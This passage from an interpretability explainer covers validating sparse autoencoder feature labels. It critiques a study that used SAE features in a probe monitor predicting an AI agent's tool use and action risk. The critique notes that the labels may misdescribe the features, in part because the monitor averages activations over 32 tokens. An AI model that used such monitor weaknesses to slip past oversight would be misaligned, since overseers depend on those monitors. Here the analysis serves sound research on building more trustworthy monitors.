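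The evidence supports the label "activates mostly on text about something paid for but not received; in the prompts tested, it makes 'refund' more likely relative to 'discount'". The researcher also records which tests are missing, because each gap rules out a stronger claim for now:

| Not tested | Claim that still lacks support |
| --- | --- |
| Text in other languages | The feature represents non-delivery in any language |
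| Amplification | Steering with the feature makes the model offer refunds |
| Similar features, for example with discrimination scoring | This is the only feature for non-delivery |
| SAEs with other random seeds or sizes | Non-delivery is a basic unit of the model's computation |
| Questions about who owes whom money | The model uses the feature to reason about debts |

### Reporting a label with its evidence

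A study may test its features separately without testing their labels. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained linear probes on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs to use an external tool, such as a search for financial data. They used a language model to label some of the most predictive features, based on the text that activated them most. The paper presents these labels as a way to make the features easier to interpret and doesn't report a separate test of them.

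The labels do little to explain why the features are useful. In GPT-OSS 20B, the top five features for predicting tool use had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". None of the labels mentioned tools. The legal language and coordinates features were also among the top five for predicting how risky the next action would be.

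When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten most important features for GPT-OSS, the probe's prediction changed for four of ten steps. Removing random features had negligible effects, though random features are a weak control if most of them are inactive. Tatsat and Shater note that they removed the features from the probe's input, not from the running model, so the ablation supports the claim that the probe relies on them but doesn't show that the agent does.

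The paper is less cautious when it calls the monitor auditable because a warning can be traced to named features. An auditor could trace a warning to a feature labeled "legal and formal language", but the label might not describe what the feature responded to. The monitor averages the model's activations over 32 tokens before passing them to the SAE. Because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear, a feature's activation on this average can differ from its average activation on the individual tokens. A label based on individual tokens might therefore be inaccurate for the monitor, and testing it would require the same averaging.

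A published label should come with the model, layer and exact SAE it applies to, the label's source, the tests it passed or failed, and the controls. Bal recommends repeating the validation whenever someone retrains the SAE and testing each feature for its intended use, so monitoring requires evidence about when the feature activates, and steering requires evidence about the effects of changing it.
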